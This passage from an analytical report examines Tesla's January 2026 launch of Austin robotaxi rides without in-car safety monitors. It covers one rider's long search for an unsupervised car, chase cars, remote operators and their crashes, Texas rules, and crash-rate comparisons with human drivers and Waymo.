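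A trip might start and end inside the inner area while the fastest route runs outside it or along a highway. Tesla would then have had to send a monitored car or accept a slower route. Riders can also change their destination while the car is on its way, according to Tesla's guide. If a rider assigned an unsupervised car then chose a destination in north Austin, Tesla would have had to refuse the change or send a different car, and it is not known which it did.

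If the inner boundary enclosed 20 of the 245 square miles, which is only a guess, it would cover about 8% of the total area. If trips also began and ended at random points in the whole area, the chance that both ends of a trip fell inside the boundary would be 8% of 8%, or about one in 150. If the boundary enclosed half of the total area, the chance would be one in four. Real trips are mostly short and cluster in busy places, so the true share could be much higher for people who lived or stayed in south Austin. But for someone who ordered rides all over the city, most trips would have been ineligible for an unsupervised car, even if one was available.

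The 3 June expansion removed this obstacle, so a car without a monitor could now make the trip to north Austin. Riders still could not choose whether their car had a monitor, because Tesla Oracle reported that Tesla was still running both kinds. Cars of either kind could also be hard to get, and Reuters reported that customers sometimes waited more than half an hour. The choice stopped mattering only later in the year, when The Next Web reported that none of the Austin rides tracked over two weeks had a monitor.

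## Why did visiting riders fail to get an unsupervised car?

Riders could not ask for a car without a monitor, so the only way to find one was to keep ordering rides. Some Tesla fans travelled to Austin to do that after the announcement, and for about a week the best known of them got only cars with monitors. This was most likely because Tesla was running only one or two unsupervised cars, on a few streets and for part of the day. Electrek took the failures as a sign that the launch had been a stunt, and Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was saving the cars for loyal fans.

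### David Moss's search

An article by Klender for Teslarati drew attention to the problem. It reported that riders who had traveled to Austin were struggling to get a car without a monitor, though it named only David Moss. Moss was known among Tesla owners for driving more than 10,000 miles on version 14 of FSD without intervening. He arrived in Austin the week of the launch and spent "the better part of four days" trying to get an unsupervised ride, but still had not had one after 38 attempts.

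Klender found the difficulty of getting an unsupervised car understandable because only a handful of cars in the fleet had no monitor, and he called the slow start a good strategy that put safety first. He was interested in how quickly Tesla could add more. He also wrote that Tesla had described the rollout as a "controlled test". In the post he quoted in support, however, Elluswamy wrote only that a few unsupervised cars would be mixed into the fleet and that their share would rise, so the word "controlled" may well be Klender's own.

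The article was out by 27 January, when Addington (2026) retold it in *Tesla's limited robotaxi service in Austin faces scaling challenges*. Addington wrote that Moss tried 38 times to hail a car without a monitor and "never succeeded in getting a ride", which makes it sound as if no car came. Moss did get rides, but in cars with monitors. His next count, in a post that Electrek reproduced, was "42 Tesla Robotaxi Rides, 42 L's" (losses), so the 38 attempts were almost certainly completed rides too. Addington also wrote that Tesla acknowledged problems with scaling, but it was Klender who had raised the question.

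Gizmodo (2026) dated Moss's post about 42 rides to Tuesday 27 January and wrote that the monitor had been behind the wheel on all of them. The post doesn't support the claim about the monitors, since Moss said only that it was his fifth ride in a row with the monitor in the driver's seat. By the night of Wednesday 28 January, he had taken 54 rides and still had not found an unsupervised car.

Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check*, published in February 2026, reported that Moss eventually got a ride without a monitor after taking 58 rides over a week. The article did not give the date. Moss had taken 12 rides between the Tuesday and Wednesday posts, and at that pace he would have reached 58 on Thursday 29 January, a week after the launch.

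| Date | Moss's count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 27 January | 38 | Monitor every time |
| 27 January | 42 | Monitor every time |
| Night of 28 January | 54 | Monitor every time |
| Probably 29 January | 58 | Followed by one ride without a monitor |

Accounts that end at 38 or 42 rides leave out that the search eventually succeeded. Most of the argument about what the search meant took place before then.

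### How unlikely were 42 misses?

A visitor could easily have taken many rides in a row without getting an unsupervised car through bad luck, because there were so few of them. Suppose two of 45 cars had no monitor, as observers estimated at the launch, and each ride drew one of the 45 at random. The chance of missing an unsupervised car would be 43/45, or 95.6%, on a single ride and (43/45)^42, or about 15%, on 42 rides in a row. A rider would need 22 or 23 rides on average to get one.

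The answer depends heavily on the number of cars, which nobody outside Tesla knew for certain.

| Cars without monitors | Chance of 42 misses | Chance of 58 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 45 | 39% | 27% |
| 2 of 45 | 15% | 7% |
| 4 of 45 | 2% | 0.5% |

Moss's experience was unremarkable if Tesla had only one unsupervised car, but he was very unlucky if it had four and riders had a fair chance at all of them. By the end of March, Electrek put the number at four to eight in an Austin fleet of 37 to 42. Even at the lowest of those ratios, four in 42, a rider with a fair chance at every car would have a 1.5% probability of missing the unsupervised ones 42 times in a row.

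The rides were not random draws from the whole fleet, though, and some of the reasons raise the odds of getting an unsupervised car while others lower them. Many of the 45 cars were parked at any given time. If ten were working and both unsupervised cars were among them, the chance of a miss would fall to 80% a ride, and 42 misses in a row would happen about once in 12,000 tries. That is so unlikely that either the unsupervised cars must have been mostly off the road, or many of Moss's trips must have been ones they couldn't make.

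Successive rides were also connected. If the app sends the nearest free car, a rider who gets out and immediately orders again may well get the same car. Forty-two rides might then count as only about ten separate draws, and with two unsupervised cars in 45, all ten draws would miss them 63% of the time. Moss's five consecutive rides with someone in the driver's seat might be an example of this, although Tesla might also have moved its monitors behind the wheel because of icy roads.

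Moss's results may also reflect selection bias, since he made the news because he kept failing to get an unsupervised car. If five fans had each taken 42 rides, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them would fail every time, and the news would have covered that rider. However, Electrek reported that other riders had similar experiences and found nobody who had succeeded in the days after the launch, which weakens this explanation.

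### Streets the cars could not use

Riders could not get an unsupervised car for a trip outside the inner area. Electrek reported in February that the unsupervised rides were confined to "a tiny corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street", a more precise location than the "South Austin" of later descriptions. Electrek inferred that Tesla kept to a small, mapped area to limit the chance of accidents.

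The corridor could account for most of Moss's bad luck. There is no record of where each of his 42 rides began and ended, and he may not have known about the corridor, which Tesla had not mentioned when it announced the rides. If half of his trips fell inside it, and each of those drew a car at random from the 45, the chance of never getting an unsupervised car rises from 15% to 39%. If a quarter did, it rises to 63%. A rider who knew the boundary could have improved the odds a lot by taking short trips within it.

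Tesla evidently had enough cars in the area but was willing to send out too few of them with nobody in the front seats. Moss complained that the mapping cars he kept seeing "could be on the app", but Tesla was using those vehicles and its employees there for something else.

### The ice storm and the two-day pause

A winter storm disrupted travel in Austin from Saturday 24 January, two days after the announcement. The city opened its emergency operations centre at noon that day, and the National Weather Service issued an ice storm warning in the afternoon. The City of Austin's *Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center Update on Winter Storm Response* (2026) reported that freezing rain was expected from about 6 p.m. and relayed a forecast that travel would be "near impossible". Buses and trains stopped at 4 p.m. and did not run on Sunday. The City of Austin's *Overnight Winter Storm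 Response Updates from Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center* (2026) reported that ice still covered most major roads at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, though they were expected to be clear by midday. Police took calls about 187 crashes between Sunday and Tuesday, according to the City of Austin's *Winter Storm Response Operations Wind Down, City Returns to Normal Operations* (2026).

Electrek reported on 28 January that Tesla had stopped its robotaxi service for two days. The bus system had also stopped, and Tesla's whole service normally shut down in rain, so the stop was little evidence of a problem specific to the unsupervised cars.

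The storm is a poor explanation for Moss's failure to get an unsupervised car, because he was counting rides he had taken, and a suspended service sends no cars. He had finished 38 rides by Tuesday at the latest. Since the roads were frozen from Saturday evening, he probably took most of those in ordinary weather between Thursday and Saturday. He took another 12, all with a monitor aboard, between Tuesday's post and Wednesday night, after the roads had thawed. Tesla may have held the unsupervised cars back longer than the rest, perhaps because the city was warning that meltwater could refreeze overnight. That would explain the rides on Tuesday and Wednesday but not the earlier ones.

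The storm did shorten the test. Riders had about two days between Musk's post and the first freezing rain to look for one or two cars, and then most of them had to stay indoors until Tuesday.

### How often a ride was available

Moss also found it "tough to get a ride on the app" at all. Electrek reported in February, using Robotaxi Tracker's data, that the Austin service had been available for only 19% of its operating hours over the previous 48 hours, about half the December figure. Electrek estimated that Tesla had no more than two dozen cars active in Austin during the week.

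Low availability limits how many rides a visitor can take, and someone in town for a weekend might manage five or ten. If two of 45 cars are unsupervised, a visitor who takes ten rides has a 63% chance of never getting one. But availability cannot explain why the cars that did come had monitors. Moss had already taken 42 rides, so for him it mattered more whether the unsupervised cars were among the few that Tesla had switched on.

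### Did Tesla pause the unsupervised rides?

Electrek wrote on 28 January that the unsupervised service "appears to have been scaled back or paused entirely". Its reasons were that no rider had reported an unsupervised ride since the launch and that most rides had monitors "back inside the vehicle". The second reason is misleading because most of the cars had never lost their monitors. Moss's 42 rides cannot show whether Tesla had put any monitors back.

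On 6 February, Tangermann (2026) made the claim more firmly in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, writing that Tesla had quietly paused its unsupervised rides the week before and that there currently seemed to be none. He quoted no statement from Tesla. When someone posted the passage in a Motley Fool investors' forum thread, *Tesla pauses operation of "unsupervised" robotaxis*, another member replied that people were still posting about unsupervised rides in Austin. An anonymous forum reply is weak evidence, but Moss's success also suggests the rides continued, since it came after Electrek first reported the possible pause.

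Musk's remarks on the 28 January earnings call also count against a complete stop. According to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*, he said that Tesla was giving paid rides without a monitor and that "as of maybe yesterday or so" no chase car was following. If this was accurate, at least one unsupervised car was out on about 27 January, after the ice had melted. However, AllMind's transcript reads "these are paid rides", while MarketBeat (2026) has "these were paid rides", which could describe rides that had already ended.

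Electrek's February report says that the rides stopped and vanished from the tracker within a week of the announcement, but then says that "very few" had been available since. The second description fits the evidence better. Tesla probably ran the cars only on some days. With one or two cars and a tracker that relies on people's photographs, a few idle days would look just like a pause.

### Did Tesla choose who got one?

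Gizmodo theorized that the rides were previews for "extremely loyal Tesla influencers", perhaps always with a human-driven car following. The two known launch-day riders fit this theory, since one was a former Tesla engineer and the other, Joe Tegtmeyer, was a devoted follower of the company. Gizmodo asked Tesla whether any paying customer had ridden without a monitor but had received no answer by publication.

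The launch-day riders are weaker evidence than they seem for Gizmodo's theory that Tesla was giving previews to influencers. People who film their robotaxi rides and post them on X within hours are mostly fans, so the first videos would have come from fans however Tesla assigned the cars. Moss's failure to get an unsupervised car is a bigger problem for the theory. He was one of the most loyal and best-known Tesla enthusiasts, he was in Austin, and he was announcing every failed attempt to an audience that Tesla cared about. If Tesla was giving previews to influencers, it had every reason to send him a car on the first day. Gizmodo cited his search to show that paying customers couldn't get the rides, but it shows just as well that being an influencer was not enough.

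Musk told investors on a call that these were "just sort of randomly selected paid rides". Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI*, reported the remark and added that it was unclear how many there had been. If true, the remark rules out the theory, at least for the rides Musk meant. But he did not explain how the selection worked, and his figures on the same call were hard to reconcile with other people's. He said that Tesla had 500 robotaxis across Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, whereas Electrek found about 200 in independent trackers, which is a large gap even though the trackers miss some cars.

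Nothing on record rules out two narrower versions of Gizmodo's idea. Tesla could have picked its riders on the first day and let the app assign the cars after that. It could also have noticed Moss's posts and sent him an unsupervised car to end the bad publicity, but the only evidence for this is that he got one after several outlets had written about him.

### Electrek's case that the launch was a stunt

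On the day of the earnings call, Electrek called the launch "another marketing stunt", basing much of its case on the timing. Musk had just claimed at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Tesla had solved autonomy. The announcement came six days before Tesla reported its results, after a year of falling vehicle sales, and two days before a storm that made the claim harder to check. Investors did respond to the announcement. Tesla's shares rose, and Claims Journal reported that Uber's and Lyft's fell more than 3% before recovering some of the loss.

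Electrek also cited a precedent for expecting Tesla not to continue the unsupervised rides. In June 2025 a Model Y drove itself 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to a customer's home, and Musk celebrated the "first fully autonomous delivery". Seven months later, Electrek reported that Tesla had not made a second one, although delivering cars this way to every Austin buyer would have saved it a good deal of money.

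The timing of the launch hints at Musk's motives but is weak evidence about the cars. Tesla had promised to remove the monitors by the end of 2025 and was three weeks late, so a launch shortly before the late-January results was likely in any case. Companies also time the release of real products to please investors. Tesla could have seen the storm coming, since city crews had begun treating the roads on the evening of the announcement, but the ice kept Tesla from showing off more rides as well as keeping fans from looking for them.

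Electrek's better argument was that riders would be "posting videos constantly" if Tesla really had unsupervised cars on the road. A rough calculation supports part of this. On the first day of the service in June 2025, 10 to 20 cars gave 112 rides, or about 6 to 11 each. At that pace, two unsupervised cars would have given 45 to 90 rides in the four days of service between 23 and 28 January. Most passengers don't post about a taxi ride, but fans were in town looking for these cars, so somebody should have posted a video. Tesla was probably running the cars for far less than a full day.

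That also fits a cautious rollout in its first week. Musk stressed caution on the earnings call, according to MarketBeat's summary, and chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja said the fleet was in an "early phase" with a lot of validation and testing still to do. A second car and driver may also have followed each unsupervised car, which would have given Tesla a practical reason to keep the hours short.

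Moss's 42 straight rides without an unsupervised car are not enough to show which account is right. If Tesla had stopped the unsupervised rides, 42 misses were certain. If two cars were available at random to everyone, the chance of 42 misses was 15%, so the streak was nearly seven times as likely under a complete stop. But if the two cars could have served only a quarter of his trips, because of the corridor or because they were parked, the chance was 63%, which makes the streak only weak evidence for a complete stop over a tightly limited service. The streak is also not evidence of how well the cars drove, since Moss had not yet ridden in one.

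The two accounts made different predictions for the following months. Electrek had written that the rides were a demonstration "never to be repeated", but Moss got one within days. When Tesla enlarged the unsupervised area in March, Electrek called that real progress, though it still considered the service a "technology demonstration". The Next Web also reported unsupervised rides later in the year. Electrek was wrong that the programme would end, but it was right on 28 January that a customer who opened the app had almost no chance of getting the ride Musk had announced.

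## Who was still watching the cars without monitors?

Tesla staff may still have been watching the cars that carried customers without an employee inside. On launch day, other Teslas followed the robotaxis through traffic. Tesla also had remote staff who could send guidance to a car or drive it slowly themselves.

A monitor inside the car was best placed to prevent a crash because they could see the road directly and reach a stop button. If a monitor takes one second to react, a car going 30 miles an hour travels 44 feet before it starts to brake. Anyone outside the car has a worse view and needs a data link to stop it, so they would usually take longer to intervene.

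### The black Teslas of 22 January

The main evidence for chase cars is a video Joe Tegtmeyer filmed on launch day. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* quotes him saying of a chase car, "I think they're using that for validation." Find Way's *Elon Musk claims Tesla robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors* (2026), a blog's copy of a Mashable article, reports that a black Model Y followed the robotaxi for the whole ride. Accounts of the number of cars differ. Electrek saw two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, while Landymore, in *There's Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*, described two black Teslas behind one red robotaxi.

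Musk and Tesla both reshared the video, so "secretly" is unfair. But neither explained the black cars, and Tesla called the ride "full unsupervised".

Electrek concluded the same day that Tesla had only moved its monitors to another car, where they were "undoubtedly" ready to intervene. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, made the same claim a day later. Hurd and Landymore both credited Electrek, so their articles add little independent evidence. The video shows Teslas following robotaxis, but not whether the people in the cars behind could stop a robotaxi, or whether their job was to supervise it, record how it drove or collect it if it got stuck.

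Tesla seems to have removed the monitors from inside the cars and kept, or brought back, the chase cars. Chase cars had already followed robotaxis in June 2025, when every robotaxi still had a monitor aboard, so the claim that Tesla "moved" the monitors is also doubtful.

A person in a chase car can see the robotaxi's brake lights, its position in the lane and the traffic around it, but the robotaxi blocks part of the view ahead. To prevent a crash, that person would need a wireless stop button or something similar, and nobody outside Tesla has shown that the chase cars had one. Without one, the person could still shield a stalled robotaxi from traffic, help the passenger, or get in and drive it away. A reader commenting on Electrek's article pointed out that if one person was supervising both the chase car and the robotaxi, and both were running FSD, the software might make the same mistake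 in both at once.

Tegtmeyer's guess and Electrek's conclusion could both be right, since an engineer validating the software also has to watch for its mistakes. Somebody in the black cars was probably watching for trouble, because Tesla had little other reason to send a second car and driver. How much they could have done about it is unknown.

Electrek and Landymore both objected that Tesla could not send a chase car after every robotaxi once it had thousands of them. This is a good argument against using chase cars permanently, but Electrek accepted that they were a temporary measure for testing. The chase cars cost Tesla little when it had only one or two unsupervised robotaxis. Electrek's better complaint was that Musk had left them out of the announcement.

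### When the chase cars stopped

Musk acknowledged the chase cars on the 28 January earnings call, saying they were gone. His remark, in the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), implies that they had followed the unsupervised cars until about 27 January, though he was unsure of the date. On the call, he did not explain what the chase cars had been for or mention remote operators.

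Outsiders had little chance to check, because no rider had reported an unsupervised trip since launch day. Gizmodo (2026) asked Tesla whether any of the rides had involved a chase car, but got no answer before it published.

Five days before the call, Hurd had expected the chase cars to stay as long as FSD sometimes needed human help. He thought a recent software change had made Tesla more confident. FSD used to hand control to the driver immediately after some errors, but the new version keeps trying to recover by itself. A car with empty front seats needs something like this because nobody is there to take over.

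Some later articles still mentioned chase cars. DSHR's Blog (2026) wrote in late February that the human in Austin was in the passenger seat "or in a chase car", and Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* wrote that a monitor "might" still be following in a separate car. Neither described a new sighting. The last reported sightings seem to be from launch day, so nothing contradicts Musk's date, but no rider has confirmed it.

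### What remote operators could do

Tesla gave its fullest account of its remote staff to Senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 asked seven companies how they used such staff. Most replied that their staff could only give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), for example, states that nobody could remotely drive one of Aurora's driverless trucks. But Tesla's public policy director, Karen Steakley, wrote in a letter of 26 March that remote operators could take direct control of a car as a last resort.

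Steakley wrote that an operator normally connects to a car only after its software or a rider makes a request and Tesla's internal software assigns the case. The operator can talk to the rider, advise the car, change its path or destination, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems, or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If none of this works, the operator can take over driving once the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Elsewhere in the letter, though, Steakley wrote that direct control could begin only from a standstill. The operators worked in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, with the Palo Alto team serving as extra backup for Austin.

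If this is how Tesla worked in January, a remote operator could not replace the monitor. An operator who is waiting for requests will not notice a car drifting into the wrong lane, and one who can take over only at walking pace cannot prevent a collision at 30 miles an hour. Steakley's examples of remote commands do not include an emergency stop, though she did not present them as a complete list. The arrangement is designed for a car that has stopped and cannot continue on its own.

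Tesla may also have had other people watching more closely. On launch day Electrek wrote of "heavy remote monitoring", citing a photograph of Tesla's control room with steering wheels in the background. The steering wheels fit with what Tesla later told Markey about remote driving, but the photograph does not show how often anyone used them or whether anyone watched a whole trip. Tesla had only one or two unsupervised cars in January, so it could easily have assigned someone to watch each one continuously, even if it had stopped doing so by March.

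Tesla did not answer Markey's questions about how often operators stepped in, how long the data link delayed them, whether they had contributed to any crashes, or what internal rules governed their work. Steakley wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to say how often operators stepped in, but called Tesla's refusal especially concerning because its operators could drive the cars.

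The delay matters much more to someone who is driving than to someone giving advice. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 feet at 10 miles an hour and 13 feet at 30. Tesla's speed limit therefore makes a delay less dangerous, but the car could still hit something close to it.

### Crashes with a remote operator driving

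Tesla's remote operators had crashed two cars before the company wrote to Markey. This became public in May 2026, when Tesla released descriptions of 17 crashes it had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that collects reports of automated-vehicle crashes. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla had been the only operator to fully redact every description. The reports ran from July 2025 to March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) noted that human drivers were at fault in a good number of the crashes.

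In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph (Electrek, 2026). Both speeds are just below the limit Tesla gave Markey.

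Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both crashes happened in Austin, with a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers aboard. The monitor's position is a little surprising for July 2025, when monitors sat in the passenger seat on city trips with passengers, but Tesla may have seated them differently when there were no passengers. Both cars were supervised, and having an employee aboard did not prevent either crash.

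Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED in *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* that the crashes raise questions about the coverage, resolution and delay of the remote operator's view. A person in the driver's seat can look over the bonnet or lean towards a window, but a remote operator sees only what the car's cameras send.

Another remote operator later crashed a robotaxi in Houston. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* indicates that the car hit a stump and that the crash was the first of Tesla's 22 reports to list the driver as remote. Days after Electrek covered the crash in July, Elluswamy told investors that any incidents in the fleet's unsupervised miles had involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles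 with 'zero notable incidents'*. If the Houston car had no monitor aboard, its crash doesn't fit this description. If it had one, Elluswamy could have left the crash out because the miles were supervised.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five crashes with a remote operator driving by late November, two before the January launch and three since. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Tesla nevertheless reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. For two of the crashes, Tesla did not mark the driver as remote, so only the written description showed who was driving. These were probably the two Austin crashes, since the Houston crash was the first that Tesla marked as remote.

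Five crashes show that remote driving carries its own risk, but not how large that risk is. Tesla has not disclosed how many times operators have driven its cars, and most successful rescues would leave no public record, so the five crashes could come from 50 attempts or 50,000.

Waymo also relies on remote staff, but they don't drive its cars. Waymo's letter to Markey describes about 70 people on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or over 40 cars each, although not every car is on the road at once. They give advice when a car requests help, such as how to get round an obstacle, and the car can reject it. Messages take about 150 milliseconds each way between the cars and the US centres, and 250 for the centres in the Philippines. Waymo does have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company had never used it outside training. Motorhead found no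 remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. However, Markey's office noted that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

### Were the rides unsupervised?

Taken literally, "unsupervised" means only that no employee is in the car. The Texas Tribune (2026) defines it this way, as operating "without safety drivers aboard". By this definition, the rides were unsupervised from the first day, even if a chase car followed or a remote operator watched. It is also the only definition that a passenger or passer-by can check.

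Critics use "unsupervised" more strictly. Electrek wrote that a car is truly unsupervised only if it can drive safely "without any human backup ready to intervene", and gave Waymo as an example. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* made the same comparison and argued that footage of a ride could not show whether Tesla met that standard. Taken literally, Electrek's definition would exclude Waymo too, because Waymo's remote staff are a human backup. The definition makes more sense if "backup" means someone who is watching the drive and could step in before a crash.

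The launch-day rides probably failed that test, or at least Tesla had not shown that they passed. Calling them "full unsupervised" was misleading while a second Tesla was following, even though Musk's narrower statement that there was no monitor "in the car" was true. From about 27 January, "unsupervised" was more accurate, provided Musk was right about the chase cars and nobody was watching continuously from a desk.

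Using remote operators does not by itself make a ride supervised. A person may advise a level 4 car, or move it once it has brought itself to a safe stop. Even Motorhead accepted that the five crashes did not disqualify Tesla from level 4. But "driverless" is a poor word for the parts of trips when a human was driving remotely.

Passengers usually can't tell when a remote operator is involved. In August a rider filmed an unsupervised robotaxi in Austin creeping forwards, reversing, creeping forwards again and then driving through a row of plastic posts. The Next Web could not establish whether the software did this alone or a remote operator approved the manoeuvre or nudged the car along.

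## Did the safety evidence support a gradual rollout?

Musk told investors in January that Tesla had started with a few cars to avoid injuries and serious accidents. He gave a similar reason in July for the service's slow growth. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes the journalist Liam Denning's report that Musk called safety the "constraint".

The public evidence in January supported going slowly, because it could not show that the cars were safe without monitors. For the same reason, it did little to justify removing even a few monitors. Tesla may have had better evidence, but it did not publish any.

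### What one or two cars could test

A small trial limits the harm that bad software can do. Electrek estimated that the fleet with monitors crashed once every 57,000 miles. At that rate, two unsupervised cars each driving 100 miles a day would have a crash about every nine months on average, while 45 would have one about every 13 days. Keeping the cars in a small part of south Austin also let Tesla choose streets it knew well.

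However, two cars drive too few miles to show much about rare events. A common rule of thumb is that if a car has driven some distance without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as three crashes over that distance, with 95% confidence. Two cars driving a combined 200 miles a day would cover 6,000 miles in a month, so a month without a crash would rule out only a rate worse than one per 2,000 miles. Showing that they crashed less than once in 500,000 miles would take 1.5 million miles without a crash, or about 20 years, and it would take even longer for deaths and serious injuries, which are rarer.

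Two cars would also need well over a year to complete the 10,000 trips in Musk's example of an awkward intersection if they kept to the pace of the first day in June 2025. Tesla could use them to find common faults quickly, such as getting stuck or stopping in a bad place for a rider to get out. To find rare faults, it had to rely on cars with a person aboard, which had driven many more miles.

### What Texas required

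Texas did not ask for this kind of evidence. According to TxDOT, the state's transportation department, the legislature authorised automated vehicles in 2017. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists the rules as Senate Bill 2807 amended them. A car could drive itself, with or without a human driver inside, if it could obey traffic law, had a recording device, met federal safety standards, and was registered and insured in Texas. The bill added that the car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system failed.

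The bill also created a state authorisation for companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the authorisation became enforceable only on 28 May 2026. Tesla therefore did not need it on 22 January. The delay weakens Electrek's theory that Tesla moved its monitors in September to escape the law.

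The authorisation relies mostly on self-certification. The company acknowledges in writing that its cars meet the conditions, and certifies that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency services should deal with the cars. The department must approve any complete application. Neither the department's page nor the bill analysis lists crash data or a minimum test mileage among the requirements, although Electrek had described the law as requiring safety data. EVMagz reported that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in the state's records as an authorised operator on 28 May, the first day of enforcement.

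The state has more power after something goes wrong. TxDMV can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, though the company first gets time to fix the problem. A series of minor scrapes in parking lots would probably not meet that standard. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced that the public could now file complaints.

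### The crash record with monitors aboard

The public record showed nine crashes in Austin when Tesla announced the unsupervised rides, according to TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). Electrek's list of the nine includes collisions with a cyclist and an animal, and an 8 mph crash into a fixed object that caused a minor injury. This was probably the July crash in which a remote operator drove the car into a fence.

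Five more crashes became public in February, according to Electrek's summary, quoted in Fortune (2026). One robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight, another collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, and two backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph. In the fifth crash, a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. Tesla also revised an earlier report to show that someone had gone to hospital, according to the Electrek article quoted in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026).

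Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January. With 14 crashes, that is one crash per 57,000 miles, but luck greatly affects a count that small. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% range for the long-run average is 7.7 to 23.5 crashes over the same distance, or one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

That range leaves out the uncertainty about mileage, which is also large. Electrek extrapolated from a Tesla chart, which it read as showing 700,000 paid miles through November, but it had earlier put that figure at about 500,000. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported that Tesla's own total had "exceeded 600,000" by late January, and Robotaxi Tracker lists 650,000. The estimate of 800,000 is therefore probably too high for paid miles. Some of the paid miles may also come from the Bay Area, which would make the Austin total even lower.

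However, paid miles leave out the miles a taxi drives between passengers, when it can also crash. A comment under *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* cites a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, who found that Waymo's cars were empty for about 44% of their miles. If the same share of Tesla's miles were empty, 650,000 paid miles would mean about 1.16 million miles in total.

| Assumed mileage | Miles per crash | 95% range |
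|---|---|---|
| 650,000 (paid miles only) | 46,000 | 28,000 to 85,000 |
| 800,000 (Electrek's estimate) | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| 1.16 million (with empty miles added) | 83,000 | 49,000 to 152,000 |

### Were the robotaxis worse than human drivers?

Electrek wrote that the fleet crashed nearly four times as often as a normal driver, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average American. Fortune (2026) also compared the fleet with a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles and calculated a crash rate eight times the human rate.

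The 500,000-mile figure covers police-reported crashes, and many people who back into a pole at 1 mph never call the police. Electrek estimated that human drivers crash closer to once every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. At that rate, human drivers would have had four crashes in 800,000 miles, and the robotaxis had 3.5 times as many. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the favourable end of Electrek's range for the robotaxis, one crash every 105,000 miles, is well short of 200,000.

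The two counts may still not measure the same thing. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial contact, and nobody knows exactly how many such bumps human drivers have. The national average also includes a lot of highway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* cites a Waymo study that found 4.85 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in comparable cities, or one per 206,000 miles. Against that benchmark, Fortune's multiple of eight falls to less than four, even without adjusting for unreported crashes.

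Dividing miles by reported crashes makes a robotaxi fleet look worse than it is, as Waymo's record shows. In October 2025, Electrek divided Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by its 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash per 98,600 miles, which makes Waymo also look twice as bad as a human driver. But in March 2026, Electrek cited independent research that found 85% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for humans. Electrek's multiple of nearly four therefore probably overstates how badly Tesla compared with people.

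Tesla still did worse than Waymo, with an estimated rate 1.7 times as high despite having an employee in every car. This comparison is fairer because both companies report under the same federal rules, but Waymo's 98,600 miles falls just inside Tesla's 95% range, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Fault was harder to judge because Tesla had redacted every crash description. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell software failures from other people's mistakes. The descriptions that Tesla released in May helped its case somewhat. Alvarez's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) put the average speed in the 17 crashes through March at 5.9 mph and noted that several involved other drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. But human drivers also get hit while stopped, and the human average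 includes those crashes, so removing them only from Tesla's count would bias the comparison in Tesla's favor.

### Why the record did not cover cars without monitors

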